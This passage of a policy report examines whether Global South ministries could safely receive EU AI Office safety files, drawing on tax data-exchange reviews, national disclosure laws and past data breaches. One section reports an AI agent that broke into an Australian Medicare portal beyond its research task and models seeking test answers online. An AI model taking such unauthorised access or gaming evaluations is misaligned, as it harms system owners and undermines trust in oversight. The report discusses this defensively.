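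The Forum's support has not always been enough. According to the OECD, seven developing countries that had promised to start exchanging data by 2018 fixed their security with this support and passed a follow-up review. Eight others received support but did not make enough progress, which the OECD attributes to the scale of the problems, a lack of resources and different political priorities. By 2023 the Forum had resumed work with five of the eight.

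### Uganda's two-year delay

Uganda was due to begin exchanging data in 2023 but started in 2025. Kenya also started in 2025, a year late, as did Rwanda, which was on time. The Forum keeps its assessments secret, so the published record does not show when reviewers first examined Uganda, what weaknesses they found or whether those caused the delay.

The 2023 update lists the usual causes of postponement, including limited resources and knowledge, trouble passing the necessary laws, the cost and difficulty of setting up IT systems, and inadequate security. It gives no costs for individual countries. Uganda would have had to pay for any new equipment itself or find a donor, so the missing figures are a real gap for any government budgeting for something similar.

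By the end of 2025, Uganda and seven other African countries were exchanging data automatically. That year, their tax authorities received information on nearly 3 million accounts holding €259 billion, according to the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes boost* (2026), which gives no separate figure for Uganda.

Tunisia has had a harder time despite help from a rich partner. The Forum sometimes pairs a developing country with an experienced tax authority that provides money and technical advice, and by 2021 it had paired Tunisia with Switzerland. Tunisia was due to start exchanging data in 2024 but had not done so by the end of 2025. Morocco, which worked with France, also missed its 2025 date. Earlier pairings went better. Colombia started in 2017 with Spain's help, and Pakistan in 2018 with Britain's. A European mentor would help an AI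 ministry, but the ministry would be unwise to promise its hospitals a date for receiving incident warnings.

### Whether the test keeps poor countries out

Critics see the reviews as a barrier that rich countries built for their own benefit. Idriss Linge, a Cameroonian campaigner, argues in Tax Justice Network Africa's *EOI in Africa* that the confidentiality standards act as "gatekeeping mechanisms". He says a flawed peer review denies many African countries the information they most need, while Africa loses an estimated $88.6 billion a year to illicit financial flows. He adds that financial centres can refuse to exchange data with African partners on data protection grounds that they do not apply consistently to others. Countries must also invest heavily in reporting systems that bring them little at first.

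The Forum says that poorer countries can pass and increasingly do, and that their success dispels the "myth" that automatic exchange is out of their reach. Its 2023 update reports that only 10 developing countries had asked to postpone their first exchange, most of them by a year. Confidentiality was not a significant cause of delay among countries that had first aimed to start in 2022 or later. They had more trouble writing a very technical standard into domestic law, getting finance and justice ministries to work together, and buying the online portal through which banks report.

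This answer is only partly convincing, because the figures on postponement cover only countries that had set a date. In May 2023, 44 of the Forum's 92 developing members had not set one, and most of those had lower incomes. A government that read the security requirements and gave up would not be counted as a delay. The evidence shows that a committed country can usually pass with help, but not how many countries the test discourages from committing.

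Linge's charge of unequal treatment is no easier to check. He names no country that the reviewers judged unfairly, and outsiders cannot compare cases because the results are secret. The Forum could settle much of this by publishing how long each assessment took and whether the country passed, without describing any weaknesses. An AI confidentiality review should probably publish the same information from the start.

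Linge wants a new United Nations tax convention to let countries receive data before they can meet the full obligation to send it, which is the reverse of the Forum's non-reciprocal option. That would reduce the burden of reporting, but the receiving country would still have to keep the data safe. He also calls for a funded mechanism to build infrastructure and train staff in poorer African countries, which would do more to help them pass a security review.

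It is also hard to estimate how much revenue a country loses while it waits. Developing countries identified about €36 billion in extra revenue between 2014 and 2022, but nearly all of it came from programmes that let taxpayers declare hidden money on favourable terms. Using the exchanged data brought in only about €560 million, although many countries had just started to receive it. Many developing countries still find it difficult to turn such information into revenue, according to the African Tax Administration Forum's article *Bridging the Gap Between Tax Transparency and Revenue Outcomes* (2026). A country that waits may still lose more than the low figure for the data suggests, since taxpayers come forward largely because they expect their government to find out soon, and a country with no date for its first exchange cannot make that threat.

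AI incident reports have no similar effect in advance. They help only if someone can act on them, so before a ministry spends money on qualifying to receive them, it should make sure that it could, for example, suspend a faulty hospital tool.

### How much of the system would work for AI

The nine requirements would need little rewriting to cover AI safety information. Staff vetting, access logs, destruction rules and breach notices protect a model report much as they protect a list of bank accounts. The AI Office could adopt the requirements as a baseline now, and applicants would then know what "adequate" means in practice.

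The Forum itself would be much harder to copy than its requirements. It can staff its reviews because its members' tax administrations supply the experts, and each review can allow a country to receive data from many others. AI authorities have far fewer security specialists to lend, and a full review of a ministry in Dhaka might lead to the transfer of only two or three documents. The AI Office could reduce the work by using the Forum's method without creating a similar institution. For instance, it could ask a small team from two or three European regulators to assess one secure room and the people who use it.

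A bigger difference between tax and AI safety is the motive for including other countries. Governments wanted nearly every country to join the tax system because money moves to whichever financial centre stays out. They pressed the financial centres to take part, then paid to help poorer countries follow. Donors would need another reason to pay for security at a ministry that handles AI safety information, such as the evidence of local harm the ministry could supply.

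Tax data also arrive in a single format, on a regular schedule, through an encrypted system that over 100 jurisdictions use, so one test can cover all of the data. The AI Office's files range from a short notice that a model omits drug allergies to a detailed account of how a model responds to questions about biological weapons. The Forum's requirements would be more than enough for the notice, but the account would need tighter controls than most tax authorities have.

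Most AI files would also be sent one at a time, when a ministry asked for them. Tax authorities have a separate system for this, called exchange on request. In *Developing Nations See Tax Data Swaps Lacking Reciprocity*, Pinner (2026) reports that officials from developing countries complain about this system too, saying that other countries often deny their requests even though they have spent scarce resources answering incoming ones. A request must show that the information is foreseeably relevant to a tax matter, and Linge objects that this requires African officials to already know part of what they are trying to find out. A health ministry would have the same difficulty under the AI Act if it had to explain why it needed an incident report it had never seen. The AI Office could avoid this by sending partners a short list of recent incidents, giving the type of model and kind of harm,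 so that they could choose which reports to request.

Countries that have already passed the tax review have a head start. The terms of reference let bodies that monitor other kinds of tax exchange rely on the same assessment, so that a country does not have to pay for several. The AI Office could not simply rely on that assessment too, because it covered the tax authority and not the AI ministry. But Kenya's tax authority now has officials who have prepared for such a review and written the policies it requires. The AI ministry could borrow them for a few months, which would cost far less than hiring consultants. It should probably not share the tax authority's secure perimeter, since letting outsiders in could put the country's access to tax data at risk.

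## What surveys and national laws show about readiness in the Global South

Tax reviewers examine the office that will hold the data. Nobody appears to have published a similar review of an AI ministry in the Global South. The available evidence is surveys that compare whole countries and national laws on whether a ministry can refuse to hand over a document. The surveys help identify authorities with the right powers, and the laws show whether those authorities could keep a promise of secrecy.

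### Few AI rules are binding

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) compares the rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer of the most capable models. Eight of the countries are in the Global South, loosely defined: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

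The researchers searched official texts published by 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for every country, and often used AI to extract the relevant passages. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded whom it binds and with what legal force. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so a gap in the data means they searched and found no provision. Outside experts then checked the results for each country.

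They found 382 provisions, only 22 per cent of them in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Non-binding rules can still constrain companies. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issues AI guidance that is formally non-binding, but a bank that disregards it risks losing its licence.

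Schwab and colleagues did not choose their sample at random and warn against generalising from it. They left out defence and national security, and studied what the rules require rather than what officials do. Most importantly for an applicant, they did not examine secrecy, so their results can show whether a country has an authority with power over AI but not whether that authority would keep a developer's file safe.

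### The experts and the enforcers work in different places

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. India's AI Safety Institute, for example, has no enforcement powers. Of the 31 AI-specific government bodies, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those, a Kenyan commissioner's office, has only been proposed in a bill.

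This is awkward under Article 78(5), because the people who could understand a model evaluation often work at an institute that may not count as a regulatory authority, and the regulator may have no staff who can understand one. Nearly half of the 144 bodies in the study have enforcement powers, and about four in five of the 144 existed before they took on AI. A country could therefore name an established regulator as the recipient and lend it a few experts.

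Brazil has 18 binding provisions, more than any other country in the study, but they cover courts, elections and crime. Its general AI bill has been in Congress for more than three years. India has 20 provisions in nine documents. The only binding document is a set of 2026 rules for online intermediaries. Kenya has a strategy, a code of practice and a bill. Peru has only criminal prohibitions.

Chile and Nigeria each have one bill. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. South Africa has none, and its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 after AI-generated academic and legal references were found in the text, according to iAfrica (2026). The United Arab Emirates is better placed, with two AI bodies that have enforcement powers, including a federal authority set up in June 2026.

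The gaps in incident reporting may matter more than the missing AI laws. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious AI incidents in Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa or the United Arab Emirates. A ministry there would have little evidence to offer the EU in return for shared safety information. India is in a stronger position because its Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) lists attacks that use AI among the events organisations should report within six hours.

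In much of Africa, the most realistic recipient of shared safety information may be a data protection authority. A report by The Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan policy organisation, and France's development finance agency counts 39 such authorities in operation on the continent, up from fewer than 10 in 2015, according to iAfrica. The report also warns that governments are writing AI strategies faster than they can build the institutions to carry them out. Zimbabwe's strategy, for instance, proposes several bodies, none of which is operating yet.

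### What a cybersecurity score measures

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, scores national cybersecurity out of 100. The latest edition of its index, *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 194 countries. Countries are supplying new data between August and December 2026, and the next report is due in late 2027, according to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026).

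Officials in each country answer 83 questions (one unscored) with "yes", "no" or "partial", and must support their answers with evidence such as a document or link. ITU staff check the responses. The questions cover five areas, each worth 20 points: laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation.

Countries with at least 95 points are in the top tier. ITU put 46 countries there, and 21 of them are in the Global South if one includes the Gulf states:

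- **Africa:** Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Rwanda and Tanzania
- **Asia:** Bahrain, Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam
- **Latin America:** Brazil

South Africa is in the second tier, for scores from 85 to 95. Chile, Nigeria and Peru are in the third, which starts at 55.

These scores show that poor countries can take cybersecurity seriously. Rwanda and Tanzania are in a higher tier than Canada and Switzerland. But a high score is weak evidence that a particular ministry is secure, because most of the questions concern national institutions. A country earns points for having a cybercrime law, a national strategy and an emergency response team. None of these would stop a ministry's officials from sharing one password for a folder that holds a report on an AI model.

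ITU also acknowledges that the index does not measure the quality or impact of a country's activities. Because the score is a sum, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A country could get 5 out of 20 for technical measures and still reach the second tier if it had full marks for everything else.

A country's score can differ widely from a judgement about one of its authorities. Argentina is in the fourth tier, with a score below 55, yet the European Banking Authority considers its central bank's secrecy rules equivalent to the EU's. The AI Office would also be assessing one institution, so it should give the national score little weight, whether high or low. A low score is mainly a reason to ask who would help the ministry if someone attacked its systems.

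### Money and skilled staff

A ministry also needs people who can understand the information it receives. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, published a report on AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems deserve trust. The report, Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, draws on published research, a working group and interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

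Dias puts the initial funding for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million in 2025 for Britain's safety institute and $51 million for the EU's. The figures may not cover the same activities, so the exact ratios mean little, but accounting differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Computing power is also scarce. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's clusters of specialised AI chips. One well-known set of tests on 30 models used about 19,500 hours of chip time, and access to the commercial models alone cost $38,001. However, a ministry that received the AI Office's test results would not have to repeat the tests. It would need someone who could judge whether the results applied to its own hospitals or banks, which would cost much less.

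Staff shortages are harder to avoid. Dias reports that training is expensive and that skilled people often leave for better pay in richer countries. Someone who had read a developer's six-month plans might then join a competitor. A secrecy duty that continues after employment would therefore be especially important for a small AI team. European reviewers already look for such a duty at bank supervisors.

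Dias's interviewees came from civil society, assurance firms and universities, so the report is better evidence about the supply of experts than about security inside government. One interviewee said certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their work. A ministry might still find a local firm to certify its ordinary information security, whose standards are older and better understood.

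Data protection law can make it harder to supply evidence in return. An AI research organisation in Kenya had to use costly technical methods to test AI safety without moving personal data, although Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected people just as well. A ministry that wants to send incident reports to Brussels should first settle with its own data protection authority how personal data in them must be protected.

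### Exemptions for foreign secrets

India, South Africa, Kenya and Brazil have laws that give people a right to government information, and all four laws offer some protection for material from abroad. Each law's wording determines whether it would protect a file from the AI Office.

South Africa's wording fits best. Under section 41 of the Promotion of Access to Information Act, an official may refuse to release information "supplied in confidence by or on behalf of another state or an international organisation". The Commission is an EU institution, and the EU is plausibly an international organisation for this purpose, so the Commission's files should be covered even if they are unrelated to national security.

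India's Right to Information Act exempts "information received in confidence from foreign Government". The Act does not define a foreign government, and the European Commission is not one in the ordinary sense. A file from a national regulator in Spain or Germany would fit the wording better. For files from the Commission, an Indian ministry could rely on the exemptions for trade secrets and for relations with foreign states, but an explicit legal opinion or amendment would be safer.

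Brazil's access law protects information that other states and international bodies supply in confidence by allowing officials to classify it, so someone with the right authority must formally grade the file. The law also requires officials to handle secret information received under an international agreement according to that agreement's rules, so the AI Office could write some of its conditions into the agreement.

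Kenya offers the least protection for ordinary commercial material. Its Access to Information Act exempts foreign government information when it has "implications on national security". A report on how to get weapons advice out of a model might qualify, but a developer's product plans probably would not. A separate exemption covers information whose release would substantially harm commercial interests. On a literal reading, it protects only the public body and the supplier of the information, and the supplier would be the AI Office, not the developer. Kenya could remove the doubt by adding an exemption for anything received in confidence from a foreign or international authority.

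### When the public interest comes first

Even a well-drafted exemption from disclosure does not guarantee that information will stay confidential. In India, a public authority may release exempt information if the public interest outweighs the harm. In Kenya, a court can require release on similar grounds.

South Africa's rule is narrower but compulsory. An official must release the record if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm and the record would reveal a serious breach of the law or "an imminent and serious public safety or environmental risk". Many AI incident reports describe this sort of risk. South African law also doesn't protect product test results as trade secrets if they reveal a serious danger to the public. The exemption for foreign information would still cover those results, but the compulsory release rule can override it.

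If South African hospitals used the tool that omits drug allergies, a newspaper that asked the government for the AI Office's warning would have a strong argument for getting it. Disclosure might be right for patients, and the ministry could probably satisfy the law by releasing a warning without the technical details. But the ministry could not honestly promise that the whole file would always stay secret.

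Brazil has no equally broad balancing test, but its law forbids officials from withholding information that someone needs to protect fundamental rights in court or before a public authority. A patient injured by the hospital tool could rely on this rule much more easily than a rival company seeking the model's architecture.

Protection can also expire. In India, the exemption for information from foreign governments ends after 20 years, although exemptions on some other grounds, including harm to relations with a foreign state, can last longer. Kenyan law presumes that information is no longer exempt after 30 years. Brazil classifies information for 5, 15 or 25 years, depending on the grade. Five years might be enough for a developer's business plans, but some biological information could still be dangerous after that. South Africa sets no fixed limit for information supplied in confidence.

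### Courts and parliaments

Judges can usually see more government records than journalists can. A South African court hearing a dispute over access may examine any record privately, and the government cannot withhold it from the court on any ground. The court must still avoid revealing material that the government was entitled to keep from the requester. Court review threatens confidentiality less than publication does, since a judge can read the file and conclude that it should stay secret.

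Indian courts may also reject a regulator's own view of what is confidential. In 2015 the Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank of India to disclose inspection reports on banks, rejecting the regulator's argument that it held the reports in trust for the banks. The case did not concern foreign information, so it does not settle how a court would treat a file from the AI Office.

Parliaments' powers to obtain government documents vary more. India's government may withhold a document from a parliamentary committee if disclosure would harm the safety or interest of the state. Kenya's constitution gives parliamentary committees the High Court's power to compel people to produce documents, and South Africa's National Assembly can summon anyone to produce them. In Brazil, congressional inquiries have investigative powers like those of judges, and a minister who refuses a formal request for information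 can face impeachment proceedings.

European reviewers approved Brazil's central bank and South Africa's audit regulator even though both are subject to their countries' access laws and legislatures, so the reviewers do not seem to treat these powers as disqualifying. But Brazil's central bank can also rely on a bank secrecy law, which the access law leaves intact. A new AI regulator would have no such law to rely on unless Congress passed one.

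### Which authority could receive a file

In Brazil, the strongest candidate is the data protection authority (ANPD). It can already fine companies, and the AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would put it in charge of coordinating AI regulation. Brazil's data protection law requires it to preserve business secrets. Its officials, like other federal civil servants, can lose their jobs or face prosecution for revealing official secrets.

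In India, either the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology or CERT-In could plausibly receive shared AI safety information. The ministry makes binding rules for online companies and could authorize the AI Safety Institute's experts to read files. CERT-In has legal powers to demand information and issue orders on cybersecurity. In November 2023 the government exempted it from the Right to Information Act, except for requests about alleged corruption or human rights violations. That makes CERT-In the better recipient for a report on a cyberattack, but it would be an odd choice for one about a hospital tool. Officials at both bodies are subject to the Official Secrets Act and civil service conduct rules.

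For now, Kenya's most plausible recipient of AI safety information is the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. It can investigate and fine companies, but it oversees personal data, so it might struggle to justify requesting a report on biological weapons. The proposed AI commissioner would be a more natural partner, but according to a report described by iAfrica, the new office will lack credibility unless it is properly funded from the first day. Kenya's Official Secrets Act covers information that officials receive in confidence, though an AI law could add a confidentiality duty designed for companies' secrets.

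South Africa's communications ministry leads on AI policy but does not regulate AI. The Information Regulator, which enforces both data protection and access to information, has stronger powers. Its staff have a legal duty of secrecy that continues after they leave, but the duty covers only personal information, so a developer's trade secrets would need protection from another law or from staff contracts. South Africa would also have to explain how the regulator, whose job includes promoting disclosure, would handle a file it had promised to keep secret.

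The table gives the disclosure laws as they stood at the end of 2025, so a negotiator should check for later amendments.

| | Brazil | India | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible recipient | ANPD | IT ministry or CERT-In | Data Protection Commissioner | Information Regulator |
| Regulatory powers | Personal data; wider AI role in a bill | Online companies; cybersecurity | Personal data | Personal data, access to information |
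| Secrecy duty | Civil service and criminal law; business secrets | Official Secrets Act, conduct rules | Official Secrets Act | Own statute covers personal information only |
| Exemption for foreign information | States and international bodies, if classified | "Foreign Government" | If national security is affected | States and international organisations |
| Public-interest override | To protect fundamental rights | Authority may release | Court may order release | Release compulsory for grave risks or breaches of law |
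| Protection ends after | 5, 15 or 25 years | 20 years, with exceptions | 30 years, by presumption | No fixed limit |
| Usual time to answer a request | 20 days | 30 days | 21 days | 30 days |
| ITU tier, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EU decision on data protection | Adequate, January 2026 | None by end of 2025 | Talks began in 2024; none by end of 2025 | None by end of 2025 |

The deadlines for answering requests are short. If a journalist asked Kenya's commissioner for a file, the office would have three weeks, or slightly longer with an extension, to consult the AI Office, hear its objections and decide. An arrangement should therefore name a contact in Brussels who can reply within days.

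Since November 2025, the personal-information exemption in India's access-to-information law has no longer had its own public-interest test, although the law's general override still applies. The change gives somewhat more protection to a patient named in an incident report, but no more to a developer's trade secrets. India's data protection law also lets the government exempt its own agencies, which the AI Office would have to consider before sending any personal data.

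On paper, Brazil is the closest of the four to meeting the EU's conditions, because it has a regulator with a duty to protect business secrets, an exemption that covers international bodies and a decision on personal data. South Africa has a better exemption but no obvious AI regulator. India has capable authorities, but its exemption may not cover the Commission. Kenya has the most to change in its access law, and its pending AI bill is a convenient opportunity to make those changes.

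## What past breaches show about the risk and the response

A country can lose foreign secrets to theft even if its law protects them. Five breaches and one suspected leak between 2019 and 2026 give some idea of how that happens, how long the owners of the information wait to hear about it, and whether partners keep sharing.

| Case | What was exposed | General cause | Delay before notice | Effect on sharing |
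|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria's tax agency, 2019 | Tax records of millions, including data from abroad | Inadequate security | Probably weeks before the agency itself knew | Partners stopped sending data |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Companies' vaccine documents, internal emails | Intrusion into one application | Unclear; first companies named heard on the day of the announcement | No suspension reported |
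| Indonesia's national data centre, 2024 | Files of over 200 public bodies locked; theft unconfirmed | Ransomware, few backups | Four days to public confirmation | No suspension reported |
| Microsoft's early-warning programme, 2025 | Possibly details of unfixed software flaws | Suspected leak by a member | No confirmed leak to report | Some members get less detail, later |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 2026 | Program files and settings | Software flaw, AI agent exceeding its task | 83 days | No suspension reported |
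| France's tax authority, 2026 | Tax data on 678,000 people and businesses | Stolen passwords, gaps in monitoring | Seven weeks before the authority itself knew | Domestic partners lost access; foreign exchange unclear |

### Bulgaria's partners stopped sending data

On 15 July 2019, news organisations received data stolen from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. It covered about 4 million living citizens and 1.1 million dead ones, according to Tax Notes, although the agency said the hacker had reached only 3 per cent of its databases. The theft allegedly took place in June (Have I Been Pwned's *Bulgarian National Revenue Agency*), so the agency probably didn't notice for weeks.

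The data stolen from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency included bank-account details that other countries had sent under the Common Reporting Standard. The Global Forum suspended exchanges as soon as it learned of the breach and assembled a team of experts to inspect the agency, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019). Partners would not have to send Bulgaria anything until it had fixed the problems and passed a new review. The OECD praised Bulgaria's openness and said the breach was unrelated to the system that carries data between countries, but the suspension stayed in place.

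Switzerland's government formally approved its own suspension of data transfers to Bulgaria on 20 September, days before the next data was due. Bulgaria had confirmed to the Swiss that the breach affected people with accounts in either country, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019). Bulgaria still had to send its own data. The Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 75 countries on around 3.1 million financial accounts* (2019) shows that in October Switzerland was receiving data from Bulgaria and sending none back.

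Neither the OECD nor Switzerland seems to have announced when the suspension ended. In a 2022 review, the OECD reported that Bulgaria's partners had no concerns about how it received data, which implies that they were sending it data again by then. The suspension lasted until at least October 2019 and probably no more than about three years, a range wide enough that it gives other governments only a rough guide to the consequences of a breach.

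Bulgaria had presumably passed the Forum's security assessment before it received any data. Its data protection commission nevertheless fined the country's tax agency €2.6 million for inadequate security, according to Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*. In a later case about the same breach, decided in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove it was adequate. The AI Office could sensibly apply the same rule to a ministry that had been hacked, asking for evidence of its security instead of refusing outright to share information with it.

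### The medicines regulator kept its partners

Like the AI Office, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) holds companies' commercial secrets. In December 2020 it announced that hackers had accessed documents about COVID-19 vaccines. EMA later traced the breach to a single IT application. Pfizer and BioNTech said they learned of the breach from EMA on the day of the announcement (Security Affairs' *European Medicines Agency targeted by cyber attack*). Moderna also confirmed that the hackers had seen some of its documents, and stolen files were on hacking forums by 31 December, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

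EMA said the thieves had also altered some of the emails in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines (quoted in NE Global's *EMA says leaked COVID documents manipulated to undermine trust in vaccines*). Someone who stole a model report could alter it too, for instance by removing the results that made the model look dangerous. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to correct the forgery, which might mean publishing part of the real report.

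EMA said the breach did not delay vaccine approvals, and no foreign regulator appears to have announced that it would stop sharing information. One likely reason is that companies could not sell a vaccine across the EU without EMA's assessment, and other regulators wanted its evidence during the pandemic. Bulgaria's partners, by contrast, could hold back a year of bank data with little harm to themselves. A ministry in the Global South would probably have no more leverage over the AI Office than Bulgaria had over its partners.

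### Weaknesses in systems that ministries share

On 20 June 2024, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, hit a national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia. More than 200 public bodies relied on the centre, and immigration systems failed, causing long queues at airports. The government confirmed the cause four days later and refused to pay the $8 million ransom. The head of the national cyber agency told parliament that 98 per cent of the centre's data had no backup. The communications ministry had offered backups to other public bodies, but using them was optional.

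Indonesia's government has not established publicly whether the attackers copied any files, so the case is better evidence about losing access to information than about losing secrets. But it also shows that a ministry's own conduct may do little to protect its files if someone else runs the building where they are kept. The International Telecommunication Union put Indonesia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index that same year.

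France's tax authority also suffered from weaknesses elsewhere in government. In June 2026, a hacker got into the government's shared network through another ministry and used staff members' passwords to steal the authority's data. The authority learned of the theft on 12 August, when the hacker boasted about it online. By then, it had reset the password of the account involved and checked some of the account's activity, but its security team was not monitoring the portal the hacker used, according to *Rapport d'incident* (2026), a public report by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. ANSSI's own monitoring missed both this theft and a second one, of land-registry data, that went through a private surveyor's computer.

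The tax authority at first said it had missed the theft because of "the sophistication of the attack" (Help Net Security's *France's tax authority admits hackers made off with data on 678,000 individuals* (2026)), but ANSSI concluded that the attack was not sophisticated. A victim's first account of a breach is often wrong or self-serving, so the AI Office should want an independent investigation before it decides whether to resume sharing. ANSSI published its findings six weeks after the hacker's post, which is quick for such a report. A ministry that could promise something similar would give partners a useful assurance.

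To contain the damage, the French authority cut off staff and outside partners from the portal, which disrupted services at the authority and its partners. It is unclear whether any foreign tax authority stopped sending data to France. Three days after the hacker's post, Filippo Noseda, a lawyer who campaigns against bulk exchange of tax data, used Mishcon de Reya's *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data (CRS/BO)* (2026) to ask the OECD for a moratorium covering every country.

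### Microsoft acted on a suspicion

Microsoft runs a programme that tells selected security companies about flaws in its software before it publishes the fixes, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. In July 2025 hackers began to exploit flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, around the time Microsoft sent members the last of these warnings. Microsoft blamed some of the attacks on groups linked to the Chinese state. Bloomberg then reported that the company was investigating whether a member of the programme had leaked the details.

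The timing is suspicious but does not prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in May, so the attackers could have learned of them another way or found them independently. Microsoft has not published evidence that any member leaked them.

Microsoft still changed the programme. In August 2025 it confirmed that companies in countries, such as China, that require them to report software flaws to the government would no longer receive sample code demonstrating a flaw. Instead, they would get a general written description, and only when Microsoft released the fix to everyone.

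Microsoft's response is worrying for a country seeking AI safety information because it restricted companies' access based on their national law. A Chinese company that had never leaked anything lost the same access as one that had. A ministry could likewise lose access if its country's security services were entitled to see its files, however careful its officials were. But Microsoft kept the companies in the programme. The AI Office could respond to an unproven suspicion in the same way, by continuing to send warnings about faulty models while withholding test inputs and descriptions of safeguards.

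### The agent in the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public models, to study medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on 19 June 2026 and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

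The warning took almost three months to reach the Australian government:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
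| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The company took 54 days to identify the incident, which it found in a review of billions of agent runs, and then waited at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. If this had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI would have had to notify the AI Office within five days of learning of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice, but also ordered investigators to find out why the government had not detected the breach itself (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

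Australia accounted for the remaining nine days of delay, despite being a rich country with a cyber operations centre that works around the clock. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours, and Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear. A smaller government could avoid some of this delay cheaply by giving the AI Office and the main developers the name and telephone number of an official who must pass on warnings the same day.

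A breach like the Australian one can happen without anyone wanting the files. OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers" on several Australian government websites. That should concern any authority that stores unpublished test questions for AI models, since an agent trying to do well on a test might look for them. A ministry could hold material useful to a model under evaluation even if it has nothing a foreign spy would want.

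Deliberate attackers could use the same abilities. According to Information Age, OpenAI's agent got into the portal without an account or password, although OpenAI had asked it only to do research. Safeguards may make public models less useful to a thief than this agent would have been. Even so, a security review that an authority passed in 2024 is probably weaker evidence of its security now than it was then.

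### Why the cases cannot rank countries

The number of known breaches does not reliably show which countries are safer. The French and Bulgarian thefts came to light because someone wanted the world to know about them. A foreign intelligence service that copied a report on an AI model would keep quiet, and the ministry it stole from might have no breaches on record.

Governments also differ in what they disclose. *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission* (Noseda, 2025), a lawyer's letter to the OECD, says that one country confirmed it had interrupted tax data transfers to a partner because of a possible security incident. The letter names neither country, and the claim remains unconfirmed. If it is true, partners sometimes suspend exchange without telling the public, and outsiders cannot tell how often.

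The cases show that being in Europe does not prove a body is secure. Breaches occurred in Bulgaria and France, which are EU members, and at EMA, an EU agency. In 2019 Switzerland's list of countries that did not yet meet the tax standard's security requirements included Bulgaria and Romania alongside Belize and Costa Rica. The European Commission also suffered a breach in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Cyber attack on French tax body reveals a new enemy* (2026). European bodies may simply detect and admit more breaches, so this doesn't show that they are less secure than others. Given this record, though, a ministry in Accra should face the same questions as one in Paris, and it can fairly ask the AI Office to answer them too.

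Suspending every country that reports a breach could also discourage reporting. Bulgaria could not have hidden a theft that was already in the newspapers, but a ministry could keep quiet about a suspicious login. If its officials expected to lose all access by reporting the login, they would have a strong reason to decide that nothing had happened. The AI Office could reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance to pause access to only the most sensitive files after a prompt report, with stated conditions for resuming it, and to reserve full suspension for concealment or a failure to repair the fault. Some officials would still stay silent to avoid even a partial pause, so the AI Office would need ways to detect a leak without relying on them.

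## How a receiving authority can store, restrict and view sensitive material

Attackers stole France's tax data through a network that many ministries share. A ministry can avoid much of that risk by keeping the AI Office's files in a small unit off its ordinary network, much like the secure perimeter in the Global Forum's guidance for tax authorities. In some cases it can avoid holding the files at all.

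### A small receiving unit

Before any file arrives, the ministry lists everyone who may open the AI Office's material and gives the AI Office the list. It reports any later changes. It checks each person's identity, employment history, criminal record and business interests, and each person signs a secrecy undertaking that continues after they leave. The unit needs at least three people, because someone has to read an urgent warning when a colleague is ill.

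People on the list should see only the files their current task requires. Under this need-to-know rule, a specialist in hospital software would not see a report on bank fraud. Governments can apply the same rule to their own secrets. Pistillo and Stix describe American special access programmes, which restrict access to files by topic, even among people with the same security clearance.

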